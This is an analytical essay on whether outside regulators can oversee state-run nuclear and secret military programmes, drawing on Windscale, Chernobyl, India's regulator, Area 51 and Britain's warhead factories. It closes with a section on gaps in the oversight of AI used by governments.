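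After further reviews of the organisation of the Atomic Energy Authority, whose reactor had burned, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959. The Act required operators of nuclear reactors to hold a site licence but exempted the Authority. It also led to the creation of the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, a forerunner of the Office for Nuclear Regulation.

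One argument for exempting the Authority from licensing was that the electricity boards, which would run the first commercial nuclear power stations then under construction, had little nuclear experience. The Authority employed most of the country's reactor experts, so a new inspectorate would have had to recruit its inspectors from the organisation it was inspecting. But the electricity boards also belonged to the state, and Parliament was evidently more willing to license them than the state operator that made plutonium.

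The exemption survived in the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. It ended on 31 October 1990, when ministers removed the words "other than the Authority" from the Act through *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* (UK Government, 1990). By then it covered less, because the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels had taken over the Authority's fuel and plutonium factories in 1971 and needed a licence for them.

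The Authority therefore operated for 33 years after the fire without needing a licence. It had no other reactor accident on that scale, although waste exploded in a disposal shaft at its Dounreay site in Scotland in 1977. This record is weak evidence that an operator can learn from a disaster by itself, because the Authority never restarted either pile and its later reactors were quite different.

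### How a shutdown could raise power at Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which graphite slows the neutrons and water cools the fuel. Most of what outsiders know about the reactor's flaws comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The report includes the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg.

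Reactors are controllable because a small share of their neutrons, written β, emerge seconds after fission. Reactivity measures how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow. If something adds more reactivity than β, the reaction can grow without these delayed neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

Water in an RBMK absorbs neutrons, so when water turns to steam the reaction speeds up, which makes more steam. The designers had calculated that if the core lost all its water, reactivity would rise by about 2β and then fall below zero, so that the reactor would shut itself down. Later calculations, the earliest of them from 1980, gave a very different result:

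change in reactivity on losing all water ≈ +5β

With that much added reactivity, the reactor would run out of control.

Operators hold the reaction back with control rods that absorb neutrons. In an RBMK, a section of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods. When an operator pulled a rod all the way out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod started back down, the graphite pushed that water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the bottom of the core sped up until the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go in completely.

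This mattered little if enough rods were already partly inserted. According to calculations that Shteynberg's commission cites, an emergency shutdown worked well with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but with only seven it increased reactivity for the first eight seconds.

### The warnings of 1975 and 1983

On 30 November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad plant, the first to use an RBMK, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in May 1976 a commission of the ministry that had designed the reactor recommended work on the steam effect and on whether the emergency shutdown system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear research centre, wanted an additional, faster system. Nobody had installed one by 1986, and nobody told the managers of other RBMK plants the real causes of the Leningrad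 accident.

Engineers measured the rod effect in late 1983, during start-up tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that an emergency shutdown might add reactivity in some conditions, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many of them operators could withdraw completely.

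In February 1984 the institute that designed the reactor told the plants that it intended to set such a limit, at 150 of the 211 rods, but the limit was never added to the operating instructions. It was also a poor limit, since the commission estimated that it would have allowed the equivalent of as few as three to five rods in the core, when the existing rules required 15. An independent reviewer might well have noticed the contradiction.

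*Reasons and scale of the accident*, a page on the Chornobyl plant's own website, acknowledges that many documents had described the reactor's shortcomings long before the accident, and that the authorities made planned improvements slowly or not at all. Yet some remedies were simple. Less than six and a half weeks after the accident, the authorities announced that operators would keep nearly all control rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core and maintain a larger reserve of inserted rods.

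### Ministries that approved their own design

The Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, whose name concealed that it ran the Soviet nuclear weapons industry, was responsible for the RBMK's design and fuel. The Ministry of Power ran the Chernobyl plant. The Kurchatov Institute was the reactor's "scientific manager", and a separate research and design institute was its "chief design engineer". Each answered for its own part, and Shteynberg's commission concluded that no one bore full responsibility for the safety of an operating plant.

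The Soviet Union had strict written safety rules. Those issued in 1974 required designers to list every way a reactor departed from them and to have the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety authorise each departure. The designers of Chernobyl's Unit 4 listed none, but the committee and two other state bodies still approved the safety report in 1975. After the accident, Shteynberg's commission found violations of nine articles of the rules, including the requirement that the emergency system stop the chain reaction quickly and reliably.

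At the time of the approval, the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactor. It became a separate body in 1983 or 1984 (the commission's report gives both dates). Even then it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and produced the electricity. No law on nuclear power defined its authority, and it had few staff and little money.

The test that led to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 disabled some of the reactor's safety systems, but the rules did not require the plant's managers to ask the designers or the regulator for permission. The managers treated it as an electrical test and authorised it themselves.

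### The night of the test

The test was meant to improve safety. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine that was slowing down could briefly power the cooling pumps if the plant lost its electricity supply. They should have settled this before Unit 4 began commercial operation in December 1983, but the authorities went ahead without an answer.

On 25 April 1986 the operators began to reduce power. The controller of the regional grid then asked for more electricity, so they held the reactor at half power for about 11 hours. Xenon, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core. Shortly after midnight the power dropped almost to zero. The operators pulled out nearly all the control rods to raise it again, and accepted 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700.

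The test began at 1.23 am. Less than a minute later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, though nobody has established for certain why. As the control rods began to descend, power surged, and the pressure threw the 2,000-tonne cover off the reactor. Fallout spread across Europe. About 30 people died within a few months, most of them plant workers and firefighters with acute radiation sickness.

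### The same experts in 1986 and 1992

At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet scientists said the operators had destroyed the reactor through an extremely unlikely series of violations. They did not mention the fault in the rods. The advisory group based a report on their account, and the agency's director general sent it to member governments with the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Western analysts worked out the fault because the Soviet explanation could not easily account for so large a surge. Soviet experts first acknowledged it in 1987.

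In 1992 the advisory group withdrew or weakened several of its charges:

| What the group believed in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| An operator's error made the power collapse after midnight | The cause is unknown, and equipment may have failed |
| The operators broke the rules by disconnecting the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so, and it did not cause the accident |
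| An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor | Procedures allowed the block, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
| The operators left too few rods in the core | They did, but nobody had told them that this could make a shutdown dangerous |

The group still criticised the operators severely for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. But it now gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a weak regulator that could not resist pressure for production.

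Much of the evidence for this reversal came from inside the Soviet regulator. An article on the revised report in Nuclear Engineering International credits recently promoted specialists at the agency, which it calls a "previously impotent watchdog". These specialists had some reason to blame the designers, since their agency wanted more authority and Shteynberg had worked at Chernobyl. Their case is still strong because much of it rests on the designers' own letters and measurements.

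Anatoly Dyatlov, who had supervised the test, thought the group was still too hard on the operators. Its experts had criticised them for running the reactor with its cooling water close to boiling. In another article in Nuclear Engineering International, Dyatlov replied that the operating rules permitted this and that operators could not avoid it. He argued that if a reactor can explode in conditions that are bound to occur, the only answer is to prohibit its operation. Dyatlov had served time in prison for his part in the accident and was defending himself, but his logic is hard to fault. A Soviet court had convicted five members of the plant's staff and the regulator's own inspector, but none of the reactor's designers was among the defendants.

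### Design, secrecy and production targets

The design explains why pressing a shutdown button could contribute to an explosion. With better control rods, the reactor might not have exploded that night, but it would still have been dangerous because a failed pump or a burst fuel channel could have set off a similar surge.

Secrecy explains why the operators did not see the danger, but not why the designers, who knew about it, left the rods as they were. The operators thought of the minimum number of inserted rods as a way to keep power even across the core. The instrument that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. If the operators had known what Leningrad and Ignalina had revealed, they would have had a strong reason to abandon the test.

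Production targets explain the designers' behaviour better than the operators'. Burning the fuel for longer made electricity cheaper but worsened the steam effect. The designers also wrote that a traditional emergency system, which drops the rods and stops the reactor abruptly, was unacceptable where a plant supplied a large share of the grid's power. On the night of the accident, the operators were running a safety test, not trying to sell electricity, though the request from the grid had left them with a reactor full of xenon. Shteynberg's commission added that staff had long learned from bonuses and penalties to finish what they had started.

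Ignorance also seems to be part of the explanation. Soviet computers were so far behind that engineers could not properly model the reactor in three dimensions until shortly before the accident. The designers apparently never calculated how bad the rod effect could become, and many people assumed that the conditions for it would never arise.

These explanations are largely compatible. An independent regulator is relevant to all of them because it could have demanded calculations, spread the news from Leningrad and refused to accept cheaper fuel as a reason for a less stable core.

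### Whether a stronger inspectorate would have acted

Experts had already found the worst of the design flaws, but nobody without a stake in postponing repairs had the power to insist on them. The advisory group therefore slightly missed the point when it thought that independent review would "surely" have exposed the flaws.

The best opportunity for a regulator to intervene came in December 1983. Tests on Unit 4 had just shown the rod effect, and the reactor was about to enter service without having passed the turbine test. A regulator that could refuse permission would have had two good reasons to do so, and it would not have needed advanced computers, because engineers had already measured the effect. Chernobyl is a better case for an outside regulator than Windscale because the knowledge was more specific and the interim remedy was cheaper.

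It is less clear that the Soviet state could have produced such a regulator. The committee became separate at about that time and did not stop the reactor. A tougher committee would still have answered to a government that wanted the electricity, and could not have appealed to the press, an elected opposition or an independent court. An advisory board like the American DNFSB would have done no better, because its influence depends on publication.

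Outside regulators have also missed warnings of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the core melted in 1979 after a valve stuck open and misled the operators. Eighteen months earlier, a stuck valve had misled operators in much the same way at a similar plant in Ohio, but neither the commission nor the manufacturer made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it. The Three Mile Island accident released little radioactivity, largely because the reactor stood inside a strong containment building, which American regulators required and the RBMK lacked.

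People study Windscale and Chernobyl only because they went wrong, so arguing from them introduces bias. Other RBMKs ran for years under the same weak inspectorate without exploding. The lack of an outside regulator does not by itself cause an accident, and plants that have one can still have accidents. The two histories support a narrower claim, that when an operator knows of a fault and has reasons to put off the repair, an outsider who can refuse permission makes the repair more likely.

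### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments wrote a similar conclusion into the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 and in force since 1996. Article 8 requires each member country to ensure "an effective separation" between its nuclear regulator and any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Members report on their own compliance and question one another at regular review meetings. The convention has no inspectors or penalties and relies on embarrassment to get members to comply.

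The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civil nuclear power plants on land. It would have covered Chernobyl but not the Windscale piles, and it does not cover naval reactors or weapons factories today. A country can therefore comply fully while its most secret nuclear sites regulate themselves. Even for civil plants, the requirement for "effective" separation between the regulator and bodies that promote or use nuclear energy is open to interpretation, as India's experience shows.

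### India's regulator before its new law

India's Department of Atomic Energy promotes nuclear power and, through a state-owned company, runs the country's power reactors. In November 1983 it set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board to oversee their safety. India ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety in March 2005. In 2012 the country's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), concluded that the board was not really separate from the department.

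CAG's *Regulatory framework for nuclear and radiation facilities* (2012) explains why. The board existed under a clause that let the government delegate powers to a subordinate authority, so it had no legal standing of its own. Its chairman reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who also headed the department that the board regulated. The department handled the board's budget and wrote the safety rules. The government could end the board chairman's three-year term early. The maximum legal fine for breaking the rules was 500 rupees (less than $10 at the time), and the board had no power to impose it.

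An expert committee had recommended a statutory regulator in 1981, two years before the board existed. The auditor traced the three decades of drafts, reviews and withdrawn proposals that followed. The department returned to the subject after an accident in 2010, when Delhi University disposed of radiation equipment improperly and a person died. A bill to create an independent regulator reached parliament in 2011 but lapsed.

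K. S. Parthasarathy, a former secretary of the board, argued that the auditors lacked technical expertise, but agreed in *Proliferation of Nuclear Errors* (2012) that some of the problems they had found, such as weak control of medical X-ray machines, needed urgent correction. The auditors judged the board mainly by its legal form, which is little guide to how well its inspectors understood reactors. India's power reactors have had no accident comparable to Windscale or Chernobyl, but a serious fire at Narora in 1993 cut off the station's electricity for hours.

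The auditors also cited Japan, where a parliamentary commission had blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on "collusion" between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. Japan's nuclear safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The owner was a private company, so a regulator that is not independent enough can be a problem even when the state does not run the reactor.

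### The 2025 law

India's parliament finally gave the board a statutory basis in December 2025 through the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, an operator now needs a licence from the central government and, if its work could expose people to radiation, a separate safety authorisation from the board. The board can inspect any nuclear plant and shut it down immediately if it falls below safety standards, according to *No Compromise on Nuclear Safety Everything Clear in the Bill* (2026) in the government's own magazine, New India Samachar.

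If the board can use that power against a state-owned reactor, it will have what the Soviet inspectorate lacked in 1983. Much depends on details that the board's legal title does not settle, such as who chooses and pays its members. Private investment may help, because private operators would soon complain if the board were stricter with their reactors than with the state's, but it could also give the government another reason to want quick approvals.

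The Act reserves the most sensitive work for the central government: enriching uranium, managing spent fuel and producing heavy water. In 2000 the department had already removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which is central to India's weapons programme, from the board's oversight and left it to regulate itself.

The Act takes effect only when the government announces a starting date in its official gazette, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *India passes SHANTI nuclear bill*. On 14 August 2026 the Department of Atomic Energy published draft rules and regulations and gave the public three weeks to comment. Under the drafts, a single licence would cover building, owning, operating and dismantling a power reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. The department that runs India's reactors was thus still in charge of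 the consultation on the rules those reactors would have to follow.

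## Whether secret programmes can be inspected

A government can let inspectors into a secret weapons site without publishing what they see, and it can brief legislators on matters it keeps from the press. Governments often cite secrecy as a reason to exempt these sites from outside regulation, but American and British experience suggests that it is a much better reason to withhold an inspector's report than to keep the inspector out.

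### The case for keeping outsiders away

Pollution can reveal what a secret programme is doing. The Christian Science Monitor's *Lawsuits Allege Environmental Crimes at Secret Air Base* reports that when former workers sued over waste at a secret air base in Nevada, Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall argued that foreign intelligence services analyse air, water and soil to work out what a military site does. For example, a list of the solvents a base throws away might reveal how it coats its aircraft.

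Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. American officials call this the "mosaic theory". It gives an agency a reason to withhold even mundane information, because an outsider cannot easily tell which fact would reveal the secret. A safety report is more obviously sensitive, since a saboteur might learn from it which alarms do not work.

Every extra person with a clearance could leak secrets or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service. Some of the secrets belong to allies, who may object to sharing them with a civil regulator.

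These are good reasons to limit publication, but most are weaker reasons to refuse inspection. Thousands of employees and contractors at weapons plants already have security clearances, so clearing a few dozen inspectors would add little to the risk of a leak. Secrets shared by allies are harder to deal with, because one government cannot release another's information on its own authority.

### Exemptions signed by the president

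American environmental law binds military bases, but it lets the president exempt them. Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) compares the tests and time limits:

| Law | What the president must find | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, most sources | "Paramount interest" of the United States | One year |
| Clean Air Act, hazardous pollutants | No available technology, and a national security interest | Two years |
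| Clean Water Act | Paramount interest | One year |
| Air and water laws, uniquely military equipment | Paramount interest | Review every three years |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Paramount interest | One year |
| Hazardous waste (RCRA) | Paramount interest | One year |
| Superfund, defence and energy sites | Need to protect national security | One year |

The president can renew any of these exemptions by making a new finding, but cannot grant exemptions from some rules, including the air and water standards for new sources of pollution.

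The president has wide discretion to grant exemptions because none of the statutes defines "paramount interest", as the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008) points out. An exemption also does not have to involve a secret. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, from hazardous-waste law and other environmental laws altogether.

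In April 2026, President Trump used his power to exempt Air Force jet training over Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from water pollution rules for a year. The Oregon Natural Desert Association, a conservation group, had sued the Air Force in 2023, alleging that jets were dropping flares and chaff (material that confuses enemy radar) into waterways without a permit. The White House's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) named the lawsuit. OPB's *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (2026) reported that the order left the group's claim in doubt, and the group dropped the case within weeks.

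In the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force's Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026), a department official welcomed the result, saying the training was critical to national defence. That may be true, but the Air Force openly acknowledged the flights and the flares, so the exemption that protected the training from a lawsuit was apparently not keeping anything secret.

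The Department of Defense has long wanted broader exemptions, arguing that it cannot seek the president's approval for every exercise on hundreds of bases. In 2008, Congress's auditors found that environmental rules had caused some training to be cancelled, delayed or changed, but the department's own data did not show that this had made the forces less ready overall.

### Burning waste at Groom Lake

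The Nevada lawsuits concerned an Air Force site near Groom Lake commonly known as Area 51, a name the government would not accept in court. Former workers said the base had burned toxic waste in the open and the smoke had made them ill. Two widows brought the cases, according to Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *High court won't review state secrets privilege Area 51 case*. Helen Frost's husband Robert, a sheet metal worker, had died of a liver disease associated with exposure to chemical smoke, and Stella Kasza's husband had died of cancer. Five other workers joined them, and the court let them stay anonymous.

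Frost's and Kasza's cases ended very differently. Frost sued the military for breaking hazardous-waste law, while Kasza sued EPA for failing to inspect the base, list its waste and publish the results, all of which the law required.

In February 1995 Widnall invoked the state secrets privilege against Frost's requests for evidence. The privilege comes from judge-made law. The head of the department must consider the matter personally and then claim the privilege formally. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that the evidence would expose military secrets. If there is, the judge must exclude it, however badly the other side needs it. The case can continue if enough other evidence remains, but the judge must dismiss it if the subject of the lawsuit is a secret.

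Widnall listed ten categories of secret, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force would not confirm in court that the base had any hazardous waste. Frost called this absurd, since the Air Force had by then given EPA an inventory of the waste. The judges privately read secret statements from Widnall and a general. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of Frost's case. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

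After Kasza sued, EPA staff inspected the base between December 1994 and March 1995 and showed their report to Nevada officials with the right clearances. EPA and the Air Force also signed an agreement on future inspections. The trial judge, Philip Pro, found that Kasza had substantially won the part of her case about inspection because it had led EPA to inspect the base.

Pro also ruled that the law required EPA to publish its report unless the president granted an exemption. On 29 September 1995 President Clinton exempted the base from any waste rule that would require it to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The order left every other legal requirement in force, according to the Federal Register (1995). President George W. Bush renewed the exemption in September 2002 and notified Congress the following January in his *Message to the Congress on the United States Air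 Force Operating Location* (2003). He renewed it again in September 2003.

EPA's visit is strong evidence that outsiders can inspect even a very secret base, but weaker evidence of how well they did so. Nobody without a clearance can find out whether the inspectors discovered illegal burning, and the workers could not use the report to learn what they had breathed. The Justice Department also assigned the same lawyers to defend EPA and the Air Force. Frost objected that one client was investigating the other, but the court saw no reason to remove the lawyers.

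### Who answers for the secret

The appeals judges disagreed about whether the Air Force should have been able to use the state secrets privilege. Congress had already provided for protecting secrets in hazardous-waste law by letting the president grant exemptions. Judge Wallace Tashima thought this should replace the privilege for any information that the law required an agency to produce. An exemption makes one elected person responsible, expires after a year and must be reported to Congress each January. A department head who claims the privilege never has to renew the claim or tell Congress about it.

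The majority replied that the privilege serves a different purpose from the exemption, because it keeps evidence out of a lawsuit rather than excusing a site from a rule. Tashima's view seems better for accountability, and it would still have protected the base, since he agreed that Clinton's exemption covered everything the Air Force was withholding. However, legislators learn from the January notice only that an exemption exists, which is little help to anyone judging whether the base is safe.

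### Licensing the warhead factories

Britain makes its nuclear warheads at Aldermaston and Burghfield, west of London. The government agreed in March 1995 to bring both sites under civil licensing, and the licence took effect on 1 July 1997. The defence minister Lord Gilbert told the House of Lords that inspectors would provide "independent assurance" that the work did not threaten workers or the public (Hansard 1997).

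The operator was then a private contractor, Hunting-BRAE. A later operator, AWE plc, has belonged wholly to the Ministry of Defence since July 2021 and still holds site licences from ONR. The naval base at Faslane has no licence because the ministry runs it directly. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why Britain licenses some defence nuclear sites and not others, since the licensed sites include the warhead factories, which must be among the most secret.

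ONR's inspectors have the same powers over AWE's buildings and processes as over a civil site. In October 2024 they served an enforcement notice after workers at Aldermaston damaged an explosive component while assembling it for a test. AWE had to improve its planning and supervision, and inspectors visited regularly until it had done so, according to UK Defence Journal's *AWE resolves safety notice over explosive handling breach*. ONR said the incident posed no radiological risk. The case is minor, but it shows that outside inspectors can find fault inside a warhead factory, order a remedy and tell the public.

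The factories have been licensed for 29 years, so it is hard to argue that secrecy rules out inspection by a civil regulator. It is less clear whether licensing has made the factories safer, because nobody seems to have compared their record before and after 1997.

### Where the licence stops

The licence does not cover the design of the weapon. Under ONR's *General Agreement between Ministry of Defence and Office for Nuclear Regulation*, signed in 2015, the licence conditions apply in full while workers handle plutonium or uranium on its own. Once they bring it close to the explosives during assembly, the ministry is responsible for questions about the design until workers have taken the weapon apart and removed the explosives from the building. Experiments that imitate a nuclear explosion are also outside the licence. A letter of February 2026 between the two regulators, ONR (2026), still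 sets the boundary where nuclear material is near explosives.

This leaves a gap at the most dangerous stage of the work. Suppose AWE needs to know how a warhead would behave if a crane dropped it. Under the 2015 agreement, the ministry could tell AWE and ONR the answer without sharing the calculations behind it. DNSR, the ministry's own regulator, would assure ONR that a proper justification existed, and ONR would not ask for the details. Some of the information comes from the United States under a 1958 treaty, so the ministry may not be free to share it.

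*Regulation of Great Britain's Defence Nuclear Programme* (2024), a guide for ONR staff, tells inspectors to question DNSR, the internal regulator, enough to understand the risks. They can also fully investigate any accident at the sites. But ONR depends on DNSR for the safety of the assembled weapon, so the public has much less independent protection than the word "licensed" suggests.

Secrecy is only part of the difficulty in inspecting military programmes. ONR's guide gives the example of an inspector who demands additional separate cooling systems for a submarine reactor. These would make the submarine safer in dock, but each would need more openings in the hull, which could kill the crew if the submarine were damaged in combat. Even an inspector with full access could make this mistake without military expertise.

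### What the inspectors can publish

ONR publishes reports on the warhead factories, including a 35-page assessment of the safety case for the whole Aldermaston site (ONR (2022)) and another on a uranium facility there (ONR (2021)). Outsiders can read what AWE asked permission to do and how ONR reached its decisions, but not the design information.

The Ministry of Defence controls much of what the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can publish about the defence programme. Under their 2015 agreement, ONR had to send the ministry drafts of anything about the programme before release, and the ministry had to justify each cut under its security rules or freedom of information law. ONR also needed the ministry's consent to release details of an incident, and defence ministers reported incidents to Parliament. The ministry and ONR replaced the agreement with a new memorandum in April 2024, but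 ONR's December 2024 guide still gave inspectors the same rules on incidents.

A review before publication is reasonable, because an inspector may not recognise a detail that would help a foreign government. Requiring the operator's consent is harder to defend, because it lets the operator decide how much its outside regulator can say about an accident. The operator has reason to limit disclosure to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect security.

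### The fault at Vulcan

The Vulcan test reactor, next to the civil nuclear site at Dounreay in the north of Scotland, ran submarine reactor cores ahead of those at sea so that any faults would appear there first. In January 2012 its staff found low levels of radioactivity in the water of the sealed cooling circuit. It had escaped through a microscopic break in the metal around some of the fuel. The ministry shut the reactor down, investigated, and restarted it in November.

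Defence Secretary Philip Hammond told Parliament about this on 6 March 2014, more than two years after the discovery. In the same statement, he announced a decision to refuel HMS Vanguard, a missile submarine with the same type of core, at a cost of about £120 million. He said the radioactivity had stayed inside the circuit and the event rated zero on the international scale, meaning it had no safety significance.

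There was also a plausible security reason to wait. Britain tries to keep one missile submarine at sea at all times, and news of a possible reactor fault might have helped an adversary guess which boats were unavailable.

Alex Salmond, then Scotland's first minister, objected that the ministry had kept the problem from his government for two years. The ministry had told Scotland's environmental regulator in 2012 but asked the regulator to restrict the information for security reasons. Salmond's objection was fair, because Scottish ministers would have had to deal with the consequences of a serious release. The security argument also weakened with time, although the ministry may have needed some of the two years to decide what the fault meant for the submarines.

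Vulcan had no site licence, but regulators knew about the fault, so the complaint was mainly about disclosure. The agreement adopted a year later, in 2015, might not have led to an earlier announcement, because its definition of a safety incident excludes anything that "solely" affects whether a submarine or weapon can operate. The ministry could have argued that a small fuel fault in a test reactor fell into that category.

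### Safety reports with a missing annex

The Defence Safety Authority's 2023/24 report lists an annex called "Defence Nuclear Assurance", marked "Limited Distribution", so the public version leaves out the fuller account of nuclear safety.

The ministry used to be more open. Anyone can now read DNSR's annual reports for 2011 and 2013/14. In the later report, DNSR counted more than 60 planned inspections, over 110 reviews of safety documents and 19 assessments of emergency exercises. It also described its efforts to train inspectors for the weapons programme, where experience was scarce.

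The ministry withholds such reports because, it argues, publishing them could damage national security. A list of staff shortages would show a hostile government where the programme was weak, and a series of reports would show whether the weakness was getting worse. Campaigners reply that the earlier reports were public for years and the ministry has not shown that they did any harm. They add that Parliament is supposed to correct problems such as staff shortages, and that publishing the number of inspections would not reveal how to build a reactor.

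The campaigners seem right about figures like these, but outsiders cannot judge the whole annex without reading it, so the evidence does not settle how much the public should see. The ministry could probably publish more than it does now, since it has published more in the past.

Oversight also faces obstacles other than secrecy. The authority's report for 2022/23 reached the Defence Board, the committee of ministers and officials that runs the ministry, almost a year after the authority wrote it. Everyone on the board was entitled to read the report, so security cannot explain why it arrived so late. Defence Safety Authority (2024) attributes the late arrival to delays elsewhere in the ministry. The board's only response was one comment from a non-executive member, and the report was still unpublished in December 2024.

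### Telling legislators in confidence

Legislators stand between the inspector and the public, and they can change budgets and laws. The American DNFSB already reports to Congress on secret sites. It recently had trouble getting documents because DOE refused to hand them over, not because it lacked clearances. In Britain the defence secretary answers to Parliament for nuclear safety but largely decides what Parliament hears, much as Macmillan did with the Penney report on Windscale.

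Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the secret work of the intelligence agencies and publishes reports with the sensitive passages removed. A committee with similar access could read the nuclear annex each year. It could have learned of the Vulcan fault in 2012 and asked whether the submarines were safe, without revealing which of them might be out of service.

The evidence shows that secret programmes can be inspected, but not that inspection would make them safer. Members of an oversight body who cannot discuss what they have read have few ways to press a minister, and a minister could use a confidential briefing to keep critics quiet. Members would have more influence if they could at least say publicly that the ministry has not answered a serious safety warning.

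## Who would regulate AI built or run by a government

Civil inspectors have worked inside Britain's warhead factories since 1997, but no outside body has similar powers over the AI that American military and intelligence agencies use. In June 2026 President Trump left those agencies responsible for checking their own systems. European AI rules exclude military systems. The outside audits that six AI companies promised at the White House in September cover only those companies.

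### What the American government runs

The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission applies AI to scientific research, much of it at the national laboratories. It had 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia, which both work on nuclear weapons, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, 2026). Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

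A model that helps design a fusion experiment is not obviously dangerous, but in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) the president also told DOE to use the mission to develop AI for national security. DOE would then promote this AI, operate it and presumably judge its safety, much as the Atomic Energy Commission once did with reactors. The DNFSB could probably look at such a system only if it affected safety at a defence nuclear site.

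In the same memo, the president told military and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly. They may build their own where a commercial product would not be secure enough or suit the mission. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), assessed the memo in his essay in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. He calls the government one of the largest customers for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". For now, the American government mostly runs AI that others have trained.

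Some people want the state to build AI or take it over from private companies. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI with human-level general abilities. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it should not stay in the hands of "oligarchs". Adam Thierer opposes state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks every major technology attracts the same demand for central control.

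A milder proposal is for the government to own shares in an AI company. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of such deals overlook the benefits to the public. The company would remain the duty holder, so a regulator could still fine it, but the government would gain financially when the company released a profitable model. Outside regulation could also continue under full nationalisation. Britain's state-owned warhead company, for example, still needs a site licence. Congress could similarly keep a nationalised AI laboratory as a separate company and require it to hold a licence.

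### What European and American rules leave out

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs it. The EU had limited power to cover these uses, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. If a police force later used an army's system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use. Even for civilian uses, the Act lets each member state decide to what extent regulators can fine its public bodies, so a country could preserve something like Crown immunity.

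The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, also from 2024, does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. Both texts leave a country free to regulate its own military AI but don't require it to.

In the United States, the White House budget office sets AI rules for civilian agencies in memorandum M-25-21, which does not cover national security systems. President Biden issued a separate memorandum for those systems in October 2024, with a framework that banned some uses of AI and required agencies to test and monitor others. The agencies judged their own compliance, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirements.

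Trump's memo of 5 June 2026 cancelled Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. It called for a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days, or by 3 September. It is not clear whether officials met the deadline.

The people writing the new rules also use the technology. The president assigned the policy to the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he re-established that committee in the same month and made the NSA's director the "national manager" for national security systems. The director must also help write standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI, although the NSA is an intelligence agency that wants to use it. White House officials will review the test methods, but they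 work for the president who ordered faster adoption.

*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the memo for giving agencies little guidance on protecting civil liberties. The memo forbids agencies to use AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But it contains the usual clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a citizen could not sue an agency for ignoring it.

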